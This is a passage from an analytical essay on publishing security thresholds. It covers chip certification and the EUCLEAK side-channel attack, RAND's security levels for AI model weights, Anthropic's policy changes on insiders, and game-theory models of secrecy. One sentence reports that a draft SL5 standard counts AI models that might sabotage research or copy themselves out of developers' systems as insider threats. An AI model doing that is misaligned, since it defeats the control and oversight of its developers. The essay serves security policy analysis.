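ROCA was a borderline case of what evaluators had to rate, but another flaw in Infineon's code was clearly something they had to rate. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed an attack he called EUCLEAK. While an affected chip signs a message, its faint electromagnetic signals vary with a secret number. Someone who measures them closely enough can recover the signing key and copy the device. EUCLEAK uses the same physical effect as TEMPEST, but at very close range.

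ENISA's method requires laboratories to consider attacks through stray signals. But NinjaLab reported that one such weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the Common Criteria. According to its estimate, as repeated in a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *YubiKey side channel attack* (2024), the evaluations took place between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN level 4 for the security chips in computers and level 5 for the rest. The estimate also includes just under 30 updates to existing certificates that the authorities approved over the same years.

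Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular device plugged into a computer to prove the user's identity. He needed physical access to the device and about €11,000 of equipment, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. That sum is only just above the limit for standard equipment on ENISA's price guide, although the public record of the flaw, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), describes the equipment as expensive.

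The code was closed, so Roche bought a different card that used a similar Infineon chip but let him load his own software. He could then study how the signing code behaved before he turned to the YubiKey. ENISA would call such a card a sibling product.

A certificate does not rule out weaknesses that score above its threshold, so whether the evaluators failed depends on the score. One can estimate it roughly by assuming that an expert took more than a month to find the attack and that a proficient attacker could repeat it within a week.

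| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Copies | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Sibling product | 2 | Not applicable |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

On these assumptions the sum is 25, the lowest score in the Moderate band and below the 31 points that a level 5 chip should require. A chip that is vulnerable to this attack could keep level 4 but not level 5, and if the attack scored one point lower, the chip would lose level 4 too. A laboratory might well score the attack higher, for instance by deciding that it took experts in several fields. After NinjaLab published its method, a new attacker only needed to repeat the attack, which scores 10 points.

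The number 80 makes the failure look worse than it probably was, because much of the testing behind it was not independent. When a company builds a product on a certified chip, the laboratory evaluating the product relies on the report from the chip's evaluation, and ENISA's method forbids the laboratory to repeat that evaluation with its test software. One mistake in the first evaluation could therefore pass into dozens of later ones. Laboratories also had a few months per product, while a researcher can work on one chip for as long as they like.

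The Infineon flaw was not an isolated mistake. Roche recalls in the *EUCLEAK* slides that NinjaLab published a similar attack in 2021 on chips from another maker, NXP, and used it to copy Google's Titan security key. Those chips were last certified under the Common Criteria in 2015. The laboratories knew of this type of attack, and the 2021 paper was public, but the Infineon flaw took three more years to come to light.

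The flaw affects YubiKey 5 devices with software older than version 5.7.0, and Candid.Technology describes it as unfixable. Worried customers had to replace the device or switch to another kind of key. An attacker would still have to get hold of each victim's device, so the attack threatens a diplomat more than an ordinary user.

### What the public threshold did for closed code

The public scale helped people recognise both flaws as failures. Roche could compare his attack with the level claimed for the chips, as a police department could compare a Zylon vest with the bullets it should have stopped. NinjaLab could also use published certificates to estimate how many evaluations had missed the weakness. If the level had been secret, Infineon could have replied that nobody had promised protection against an expert with €11,000 of equipment.

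It did less to help people find the flaws. A reader of the security target learns how strong an attack the chip should resist, but cannot see the code meant to resist it. Outsiders found both weaknesses by studying what the chips produced, keys in one case and stray signals in the other. Publishing only part of a system can help little. Estonia's electoral committee had released the source code of the voting servers in 2013, but ROCA was in the voters' identity cards, whose design was proprietary.

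Neither case supports the claim that attackers come with slightly more than the published threshold. Researchers found the flaws, and the level did not help them decide where to look. The scale is useful to an attacker in one way, however, because evaluators may find a weakness that scores above the claimed level, record it as "residual" and pass the product. An attacker can therefore infer from a level 3 certificate that the laboratory may know of an attack worth 14 points or more. The certificate does not describe the attack, and the laboratory's report on it is not public.

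The laboratory may not know much about stronger attacks either. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), guidance from Sweden's national certification body, CSEC, requires evaluators to report only the residual weaknesses one band above the level under test. At level 2 they report those that need Enhanced-Basic potential, and can ignore any that need Moderate or more. This saves work on attacks that the certificate does not cover, but it leaves the certification body with little record of a product's safety margin, and keeping the threshold secret would not fix that.

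Attackers may gain more from public information about which certified products refer to which others. Janovsky and colleagues mapped these references using the published certification documents and found that at least 10 percent of the collection relies on a dozen certified components. They call these components a prime target for malicious actors. But ROCA and EUCLEAK suggest that defenders need the same map. Without it, a product's owner cannot tell whether a flaw in somebody else's chip affects the product, and the authorities cannot easily tell which certificates to review.

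### Corrections and updates since 2025

Both outsiders and insiders can correct a public text, and the scheme has been correcting this one. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) lists faults in the 2022 standard and manual over 263 pages, with a fix or comment for each. Some are misprints, but others change the meaning. For example, one table told evaluators to use the part of the standard on assurance to check security functions. The entries show what changed and whether the change is mandatory, but they do not identify who reported each fault, so the number reported by outsiders is unclear.

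In February 2025, version 2 of ENISA's smart-card method clarified who may have access to makers' most secret design information. National authorities endorsed the text in March. When ENISA published it, the European Commission still had to add it to the EUCC regulation before it became binding. Because the rule is public, outsiders can argue about how the authorities control information that they themselves cannot see.

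Keeping certificates current is harder than correcting the manual. A certificate typically lasts five years and covers one exact version of a product, so a patched version is formally uncertified until the certification body approves the change. Customers may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a patched version without a certificate. To keep results current, the Swedish certification body asks evaluators to repeat their search for published flaws if 30 days have passed between the vulnerability assessment and the final report.

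Under the EUCC, the holder of a certificate should also assess every newly published flaw that may apply to the product. The main public list of software and hardware flaws gained about 40,700 entries in 2024. To save time, Malacario and colleagues propose estimating attack potential automatically from CVSS, the common public score of a flaw's severity. This would separate flaws that threaten a certificate from those that evaluators can accept as residual.

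Anyone could repeat such a calculation, which would make the ratings less dependent on one evaluator's opinion. But the CVSS measures it uses describe things like whether an attacker can work over a network and whether he needs a user's help. They have no entry for months of laboratory work, the price of a microscope or the secrecy of a chip's design. The estimate may be good enough for a web server, but for a chip like the one in the YubiKey it would leave out most of what the smart-card table measures.

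## AI developers: published security levels for model weights

An AI developer's most valuable asset is usually its model's weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that encode what the model can do. Customers usually never receive the weights, so outsiders cannot buy a copy and take it apart, as researchers did with Infineon's chips. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes.

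Stealing weights can be far cheaper than producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that a thief who has the weights can run the model for less than half a cent per 750 words. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict that use. Thiergart (2025) says in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that the thief can also strip out the safety training.

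A developer cannot get stolen weights back, because the thief can copy them. Improving security after the theft does not protect the stolen model, just as a stronger cipher did not protect messages that eavesdroppers had already recorded. Some developers publish their weights, so they don't need to protect those weights from theft.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss security in the same terms. It accepted that companies cannot responsibly share everything they know about their defences. But if each company defines its own attackers in private, one security team's opinion can determine how much protection the public gets.

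RAND defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions unchanged.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
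| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

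The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the classes as points on a continuum, so a real group may fall between two of them.

The budget also leaves out much of what makes a state dangerous. An OC4 operation may cost $10 million, but it also uses infrastructure, legal cover and access that the state already has. Having $11 million to spend would not by itself make a criminal group an OC4 attacker.

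OC3 covers both ten outside professionals, who have skills and money but no access, and an employee, who may have access but little money. RAND grouped them because it thought stopping either one takes about the same investment, although the measures needed for each only partly overlap.

### Five levels of protection

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the operational capacity with the same number. RAND defines each level by the result it should achieve, then lists a benchmark of measures that experts consider roughly the minimum for reaching it.

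| Level | Definition | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely stop amateur attempts | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Can likely stop most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders | Two independent layers of defence; a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger |
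| SL4 | Can likely stop most standard operations by leading states | Four independent layers; a team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight independent layers; weights on a completely isolated network or in specialised tamper-proof hardware |

A layer is independent if the security team believes that it would hold even after every other layer had failed. If an attacker has an even chance of defeating each independent layer, two layers would stop him 75 percent of the time, four 94 percent and eight 99.6 percent. Real layers are less independent than this, because one mistake by the security team, or one well-placed insider, may weaken several of them.

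The words "likely" and "most" in the definition of SL4 make its threshold less firm than a vault door's rating in minutes. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A system that stopped 95 percent of them would seem to meet the definition, but it would have only a 36 percent chance of stopping all of 20 independent attempts.

### How RAND matched measures to attackers

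RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six security specialists from government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, and the experts helped estimate how feasible each one is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection.

An attack method that scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but 3 for OC4 is not feasible for the first three classes, so the measures against it belong in SL4, the lowest level designed to withstand attackers who could use it. Eight of the 38 methods were feasible only for OC4 or OC5. RAND then adjusted the benchmarks through further rounds of consultation, because some measures, such as independent layers of defence, are not aimed at any single method.

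The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The published scores are rough averages of expert opinion, so the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are much less certain than the numbered levels make them look.

RAND's scale is public, but part of the intelligence behind it is secret, as it is for the NRC's design basis threat. RAND lists public examples for most of the attack methods, but it included a few advanced ones because several experts testified that states had used them. Many national security experts also told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

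Readers can check the published figures against each other. At SL4, RAND suggests that hardware should limit the data leaving the protected system each year to about 5 percent of the size of the weights, so that sending out a full copy would take 20 years. At SL5, it allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network. For two terabytes of weights, the SL4 limit is 100 gigabytes a year and the SL5 limit is 600, so the higher level seems looser on this measure.

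The mismatch may not matter in practice. SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, its limit also covers discs and paper documents, and several people must approve anything that leaves. RAND notes that the 5 percent figure needs more research. But because the levels are published, any reader can find the mismatch and ask about it.

### What RAND advises developers to hide

RAND publishes its description of the attacker and its recommended defences, but advises developers to keep parts of their own security systems secret. Under its SL4 benchmark, a company should treat significant details of how it protects the weights as sensitive, store the relevant documents securely, and avoid discussing the system outside secure places.

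Some of this secrecy applies to the company's own staff. At SL3, RAND suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened, and says most employees should not know where the decoys are. It admits that many experts consider decoys ineffective. At SL4, most employees should be unable to see some of the monitoring systems.

This resembles the vault industry's practice of publishing the resistance time but not the guards' schedule. It also works for insider threats, because an employee may know far more than a foreign spy about how the company works and would learn almost nothing new from a published description of the attacker.

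### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted in March 2026, is written as a set of additions to the US government's main catalogue of security controls. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting. It would keep model weights in isolated "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection.

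The draft uses RAND's OC5 attacker, with the same 1,000 people and $1 billion. Besides preventing theft, developers would also have to protect their research, keep attackers from sabotaging models, and keep the systems available. The threat description includes, as a form of insider, AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems, though this version contains no measures specifically for them.

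The draft leaves many of the defence's numbers blank for each organisation to set, and the group lists the limit on data leaving an enclave as an open question. The IAEA's model DBT instead leaves the attacker's numbers blank.

The draft also requires rooms that hold the weights to be shielded against stray signals according to the TEMPEST test manual, whose limits are classified. A company without clearance could not look up how much shielding it needs, which may be one more reason SL5 needs the government's help.

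Thiergart and colleagues also publish their doubts about whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a capable state, and whether suitable chips will be ready in time. A spy could read this list, but the draft mostly concerns facilities that developers have yet to build, so publishing a suspected weakness now gives engineers time to fix it.

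In the appendix, they also question whether the draft's accreditation process gives meaningful assurance that a facility complies, compared with accreditation by a government. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its secure rooms.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They report that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole a few of these insights could save years of work.

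RAND kept the five classes of attacker and defined five matching "insight security levels" for a company's ideas. A company can, for example, aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. As in 2024, RAND does not tell any company which level to choose.

The attacker's budget is a less useful measure for protecting insights than for protecting weights, because weights fill terabytes while an idea may fit into a short conversation. The experts judged several ways of obtaining insights feasible even for an OC1 amateur, mainly because people and procedures fail. Raising the threshold from $10,000 to $1 million would not by itself stop an employee from revealing an insight at a conference. The higher levels therefore rely on dividing information, so that few people know a complete idea, and on restricting travel, remote work and communication. RAND expects these measures to interfere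 with research more than protecting weights does.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 and the excluded insiders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes which attackers its security must withstand. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework, requires stronger protection as models become more dangerous. In May 2025, the policy required a model that reached AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to have a security standard that protected its weights against most attackers.

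Anthropic's policy covered politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad methods without singling out the company. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic excluded these attackers because, it said, further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

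Until May 2025, a footnote to the promise about employees excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, and described this in its public list of changes as "a minor revision". A sophisticated insider now meant anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

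Eight days later, Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May, when the company released Claude Opus 4.

Critics noticed the footnote within days. One objected that a company should not relax its safety requirements at the last minute in order to meet them. The critic also doubted that the change was small, because Anthropic had not said what share of its staff could get this access or what "systems that process model weights" included.

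How much the change matters depends on how many Anthropic employees were "sophisticated insiders", which the policy did not say. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a developer's weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. If only a few dozen Anthropic employees were "sophisticated insiders", the footnote excluded a small group, though one that could do great harm. If hundreds could request access, it excluded much of the insider threat.

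The change was not minor by RAND's definition. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and RAND gives the example of a senior member of the research team. Such a person would probably have this kind of access, so after 14 May a company could meet the ASL-3 text without reaching SL3. The two standards were much closer under the earlier footnote, which left out only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

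Anthropic mainly defends the timing of its move to ASL-3. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model had not required ASL-3, and it adopted the standard because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Its announcement added that the policy allowed it to apply a stricter standard than it was sure a model needed, and that starting early gave it time to develop and test the protections.

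This explains why Anthropic acted in May, but not why it changed the footnote first. It could have announced that it was adopting ASL-3 early and had not yet met the part about insiders. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would have met the old wording, so they cannot tell whether the change lowered the target to what the company had already built.

A second dispute concerned ASL-4, the next level up, which Anthropic had committed in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. Critics complained that the May 2025 policy had dropped this commitment and that the company had left the change out of its list of changes. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy clearly specified the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since a policy can specify when a model needs stronger protection without specifying which attackers that protection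 must stop.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which it said would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy relies on published roadmaps of planned safety work and on regular risk reports.

Semafor reported that same month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A published attacker specification means less under such a policy, because a company that misses its security target may continue development. The risk reports could partly make up for this if they state plainly which attackers the current defences would not stop.

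### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Readers can look up in RAND's table which attackers each level is meant to withstand. But the levels are only recommendations, and DeepMind argues that much of their benefit depends on other developers adopting similar ones.

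OpenAI publishes less about the attacker. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with "High" capability and describes the expected controls, such as restricted access and several layers of defence. It does not match these controls to a class of attacker with stated resources. Critics can ask whether OpenAI has a particular control, but they cannot compare its threshold with RAND's levels or notice if the company starts to assume a weaker attacker.

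### A target is not evidence

All three companies have published targets, but the targets don't show what the companies' defences can withstand. Independent laboratories test police vests and certified chips against published thresholds. No comparable public result exists for a developer's protection of its weights.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most of the leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much weaker. She added that nobody had stated this publicly. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force she had contact with the companies, but she also had a reason to stress how much remained to be done, and her audience had no way to check her estimate.

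Anthropic had reported using more than 100 security controls for ASL-3 and limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Crouse's article describes this limit as a way to prevent anyone from taking the entire set of weights. These facts are useful, but they describe the company's efforts, and readers can learn little from them about which attackers the defences could withstand.

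From SL3 upwards, RAND's benchmarks call for an elite external team to try to break in, with access to the designs and with employees' credentials so that it can act as an insider. A developer could publish who ran the test, which operational capacity the team imitated and whether it reached the weights, while keeping its route secret. Such a report would resemble the NRC's cover letters after mock attacks, but it would be more informative because readers would know how strong the attackers were.

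*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, examined how others might verify such claims. It studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes worked less well when the body in charge, the requirements, the checks or the penalties were weak. The report then compared four options for AI developers.

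| Option | How others would check | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a new government body | Inspections, audits, government break-in tests, protected whistleblowers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Audits by outside assessors, regular scans for weaknesses | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside audits, with certificates in a public registry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
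| Self-regulation with government help | No common checks | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the judgments of Mitch and colleagues, not measurements. Only the first option is meant to make developers withstand hostile states, so only it would bring the whole industry to SL4 or SL5. The government and industry options would both publicise a company's failure to comply, which would give outsiders a verified result without revealing the details of the defence.

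Publishing each developer's verified security level, rather than only its target, would let a thief choose the least protected company whose model is good enough for his purpose. This risk is a better reason for secrecy than any fear about publishing the definitions of SL3 or SL4, which are the same for every company. A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing only whether a company has met the required level, and by giving weak companies time to improve before announcing that they had failed.

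### What the law requires companies to publish

Two sets of rules now require large developers to write down how they protect weights. The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society widely. Companies can use a code of practice published in July 2025 to show that they comply. Signatories must define a security goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". These must include non-state outsiders and insiders, along with any other attackers the company expects.

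This is a legal request for a threat specification, but it does not require numbers, so a signatory could write "criminal groups" where RAND would write ten people, several months and $1 million. It is also unclear whether a footnote like Anthropic's would comply. A goal that covers only employees without access to the weights includes insider threats in a sense, but it omits the people best placed to steal the weights.

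California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It does not require them to specify which attackers they can stop.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Companies that sign it | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
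| What it requires about attackers | A statement of which ones the defences should stop | A description of the approach to securing unreleased weights |
| What the public sees | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, with redactions |
| Who holds the full text | The company and the EU's AI Office | The company, which must keep redacted material for five years |

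Under SB 53, a company may remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow. A developer could therefore hide the number of attackers it plans for, but readers would normally learn that something was missing and roughly why. The NRC also tells readers that it keeps some details secret, but SB 53 requires a company to justify each removal to the public.

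The EU code lets companies leave details out of their published summaries if they would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, so it can act as a cleared reviewer. Its staff could notice that a company had excluded too many insiders from the attackers it defends against, even if the published summary did not mention it. The public would then depend on the office, much as Americans depended on GAO's auditors.

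SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect too late to cover Anthropic's footnote. Had it applied, Anthropic would have had to decide whether a change it called minor was legally "material", and its critics could have disputed that decision.

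### What attackers and critics could do with this information

RAND's published levels are closer to a rough ranking than to a number an attacker could plan around, so they do little to help him bring slightly more than the threshold. A burglar can drill for ten more minutes, but a criminal group cannot easily add the infrastructure and legal cover that separate OC3 from OC4. The classes are also so far apart that a developer at SL3 might stop some attackers with budgets well above $1 million or fail against some with less.

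The exclusions are more specific. A foreign intelligence service that read Anthropic's footnote learned that the company did not promise to stop an employee with access to the weights. But the service would already have considered employees, since insiders are a familiar danger in every security field, and it would still not have known what other controls they would face. The employee already knew what access he had. Either would have found the footnote useful mainly as a sign that the company was less confident about this danger than about others.

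The footnote was more useful to critics. They compared two editions and found that Anthropic had narrowed the list of attackers, which they could not have done if the list had been secret. The new wording stated which employees no longer counted, so they could also explain what was wrong with the change. This is good evidence that publication makes a developer accountable but weaker evidence that it leads to corrections, because the wider exclusion stayed in the policy until Anthropic replaced the whole document nine months later.

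The known thefts and leaks do not help decide between the two claims. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with selected researchers, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Both leaks happened before RAND published its levels, and no public account suggests that those responsible had studied a statement of the developer's defences.

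Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. The case shows that security levels excluding insiders with access leave out a real danger. However, the engineer took designs, not weights, and he did not need a published threshold to know what he could reach.

No attacker is publicly known to have used a developer's published security level to choose a target or decide how strong an attack to mount. This is weak evidence that none has, because the levels are recent and RAND notes that advanced intruders typically go undiscovered for years. A state that had stolen a model's weights would also have good reason to conceal how it chose its target.

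## When secrecy deters an attacker and when publication does

In none of the seven cases is an attacker known to have read a threshold and brought just enough to exceed it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide, can show when such an attack would make sense and when an attacker with the same information would not attack, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

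### An illustration with a sharp threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. A site stops any team of up to b people and fails to stop any larger one. A successful attack is worth 8 to the attacker, and each team member reduces his payoff by 1 whether or not the attack succeeds. His payoff is 0 if he does not attack.

Suppose b is 4 and the authority publishes it. A team of 5 succeeds and gains 8 − 5 = 3. A team of 6 would also succeed but gain only 2, so the attacker brings exactly one person more than the threshold, as defenders of secrecy predict.

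Now suppose that the authority keeps b secret, and the attacker thinks every whole number from 1 to 10 equally likely. A team of n people beats any threshold up to n − 1, so for teams of up to 11:

expected gain = 8 × (n − 1)/10 − n = −0.8 − 0.2n

A lone attacker expects to lose 1, and a team of 5 expects to lose 1.8. A team of 11 is certain to win but still loses 3. Every team size has an expected loss, so the attacker leaves alone a site that five people could have overrun. Uncertainty deters him, because his guesses about b average only 5.5, and he would attack if he knew that b was 5 or 6.

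The results reverse when the site is strong and the attacker underestimates it. If b is 9 and the authority publishes it, the attacker needs 10 people and would lose 2, so he stays away. If the same 9 is secret and he thinks b is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, he sends 5 people, certain that he will gain 3. The guards defeat them, but publication would have prevented the battle.

| Actual threshold | What the attacker knows or believes | What he does | Result for him |
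|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | It is 4 | Sends 5 | Gains 3 |
| 4 | Anything from 1 to 10 | Stays away | 0 |
| 9 | It is 9 | Stays away | 0 |
| 9 | Anything from 1 to 4 | Sends 5 | Loses 5 |

In this example, a published threshold of 8 or more deters the attacker, and at 7 he breaks even. Secrecy deters him only if he thinks the threshold could be high. If he believed it was between 1 and 6, a team of 7 would be certain to win and gain him 1.

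The value of the target matters as much. If success were worth 12, a team of 11 would gain 1 against any site in the range, so secrecy would no longer prevent the attack. It would still make the attacker bring 11 people where 5 would have been enough, which would give the police more people to notice, though this is a smaller benefit than deterrence.

### What silence tells an attacker

So far the attacker has learned nothing from a threshold being secret. Suppose instead that there are ten sites, with thresholds from 1 to 10, and each decides whether to publish. The sites at 8, 9 and 10 will publish because attackers will then leave them alone, and the site at 7 will publish for a similar reason. An attacker who understands this concludes that a silent site has a threshold of 6 or less, and sends 7 people. All the silent sites are now worth attacking, although none of them was when all ten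 kept quiet.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described this effect in separate papers in 1981. A seller who can prove that his goods are excellent will do so, and buyers then think less of every seller who offers no proof. The best of the remaining sellers then gains by offering proof too, and this repeats until only the worst have a reason to keep quiet. In the security example the process stops partway, because a site with a threshold of 3 cannot deter anyone by publishing it and would only tell the attacker that 4 people are enough.

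The argument holds only if attackers believe the published numbers and know that the silent sites were free to publish. If a weak site can claim a 9, the claim proves little. If the law forbids some sites to publish, attackers can infer nothing about those sites' strength from their silence.

An authority can therefore avoid the problem by fixing a secrecy rule in advance for all sites, strong and weak. The attacker must then guess between 1 and 10 again, and stays away. The American rule on Safeguards Information works roughly like this, because it binds every plant regardless of its defences.

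The rule has to be followed even when it is inconvenient. The manager of a strong site will be tempted to hint at its strength, and each hint makes the other sites look weaker. If an authority stops publishing a number, people may also suspect that it has lowered it. Under the rule, strong sites will also sometimes have to fight off attackers who underestimated them.

Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, found that attackers could draw the opposite conclusion from silence. In one of their examples, nine defenders in ten are weak. An attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender and one time in five against a strong one. The target is worth 20, so the expected value of an attack is about 6.7 against a weak defender and 4 against a strong one. Keeping the defences secret lowers a defender's payoff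 by 1 in each of the game's two periods, while telling the truth does not lower it.

When an attack costs 2, the attacker always attacks, and when it costs 8 he never does, so secrecy has no benefit in either case. When it costs 4, the strong defender pays for secrecy in the first period to distinguish herself from the weak one, and the attacker does not attack her in the second. It is unclear what would stop a weak defender from copying her, since secrecy costs both the same and avoiding an attack in the second period would be worth about 6. When an attack costs 6, the weak defender does copy her, staying silent one time in three, and the attacker still attacks silent defenders 85 percent of the time.

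Silence is a reliable sign of strength only if it is harder for weak sites than for strong ones. That difference seems unlikely for nuclear plants or AI developers, because clearances and locked containers cost about the same whatever they protect. An attacker who notices that only some defenders are silent is therefore more likely to suspect that the silent ones are weak.

### Whether the authority can resist cutting a secret threshold

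In the example the attacker guesses at a fixed threshold, but in practice an authority chooses the threshold, and the attacker can reason about that choice. Suppose each unit of protection costs the site 1 and a successful attack would cost it 50. An authority that publishes its threshold will set it at 8, pay 8 and suffer no attack. If the threshold is secret and attackers believe it is 8, the authority could cut it to 1, save 7 and be just as safe. Attackers who work this out will no longer believe the threshold is 8.

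A published threshold solves this problem because everybody can see whether the authority has kept to it. Because the authority cannot then quietly weaken the defence, publication helps critics and also helps to deter attackers. This argument depends on the assumptions that the authority cares mainly about cost and that attackers reason carefully. A conscientious regulator may hold a secret threshold at 8 for years, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

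*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) reaches a more general version of this result. A defender divides her resources between several targets, and an attacker sees how well each is defended before picking one. She does not know which target he values most. Bier (2005) had explained in an earlier summary with the same title that openness cannot leave the defender worse off, because she could announce the same defences she would have chosen in secret. She may also do better, because announcing that the most valuable targets are well defended can push the attacker towards less damaging ones.

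The proof compares the best public plan with the best secret plan, so it does not show that a defender should publish whatever plan she has. Bier notes that a defender who has spent badly and left a valuable target exposed might well prefer to keep that secret. The owner of the site with a threshold of 4 is in the same position until she can afford to raise the threshold.

The result also assumes that protection improves smoothly with spending, with each dollar helping less than the one before. A sharp threshold violates this assumption, because extra guards achieve nothing until there are enough to stop the team. Bier's example is air marshals, the armed guards who travel on some flights. An airline cannot split one marshal across ten flights, so it makes sense to put marshals on some flights and hide which ones.

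Security games, a family of models that researchers use to plan patrols, combine publication and secrecy. In the standard version, the defender announces the odds of each level of defence but not which level is in place. The site in the example could announce that its guards can stop 9 people on a random 40 percent of nights and 4 people on the rest. A team of 5 would then succeed 60 percent of the time but lose 0.2 on average, and a team of 10 would always succeed but lose 2. The attacker stays away, although the site can stop only 6 people on average. If the site could stop 6 people every night and announced this, a team of 7 would attack.

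An authority can publish the odds that its defence will be strong on a given night without revealing which nights are strong. This costs less than a published defence with a fixed strength of 8, and outsiders can hold the authority to the odds it announced. The method fails if the attacker can tell a strong night from a weak one, perhaps by counting cars in the car park. It suits patrols and random searches but not a vault door, which has the same thickness every night.

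### Letting some weak sites pass for strong ones

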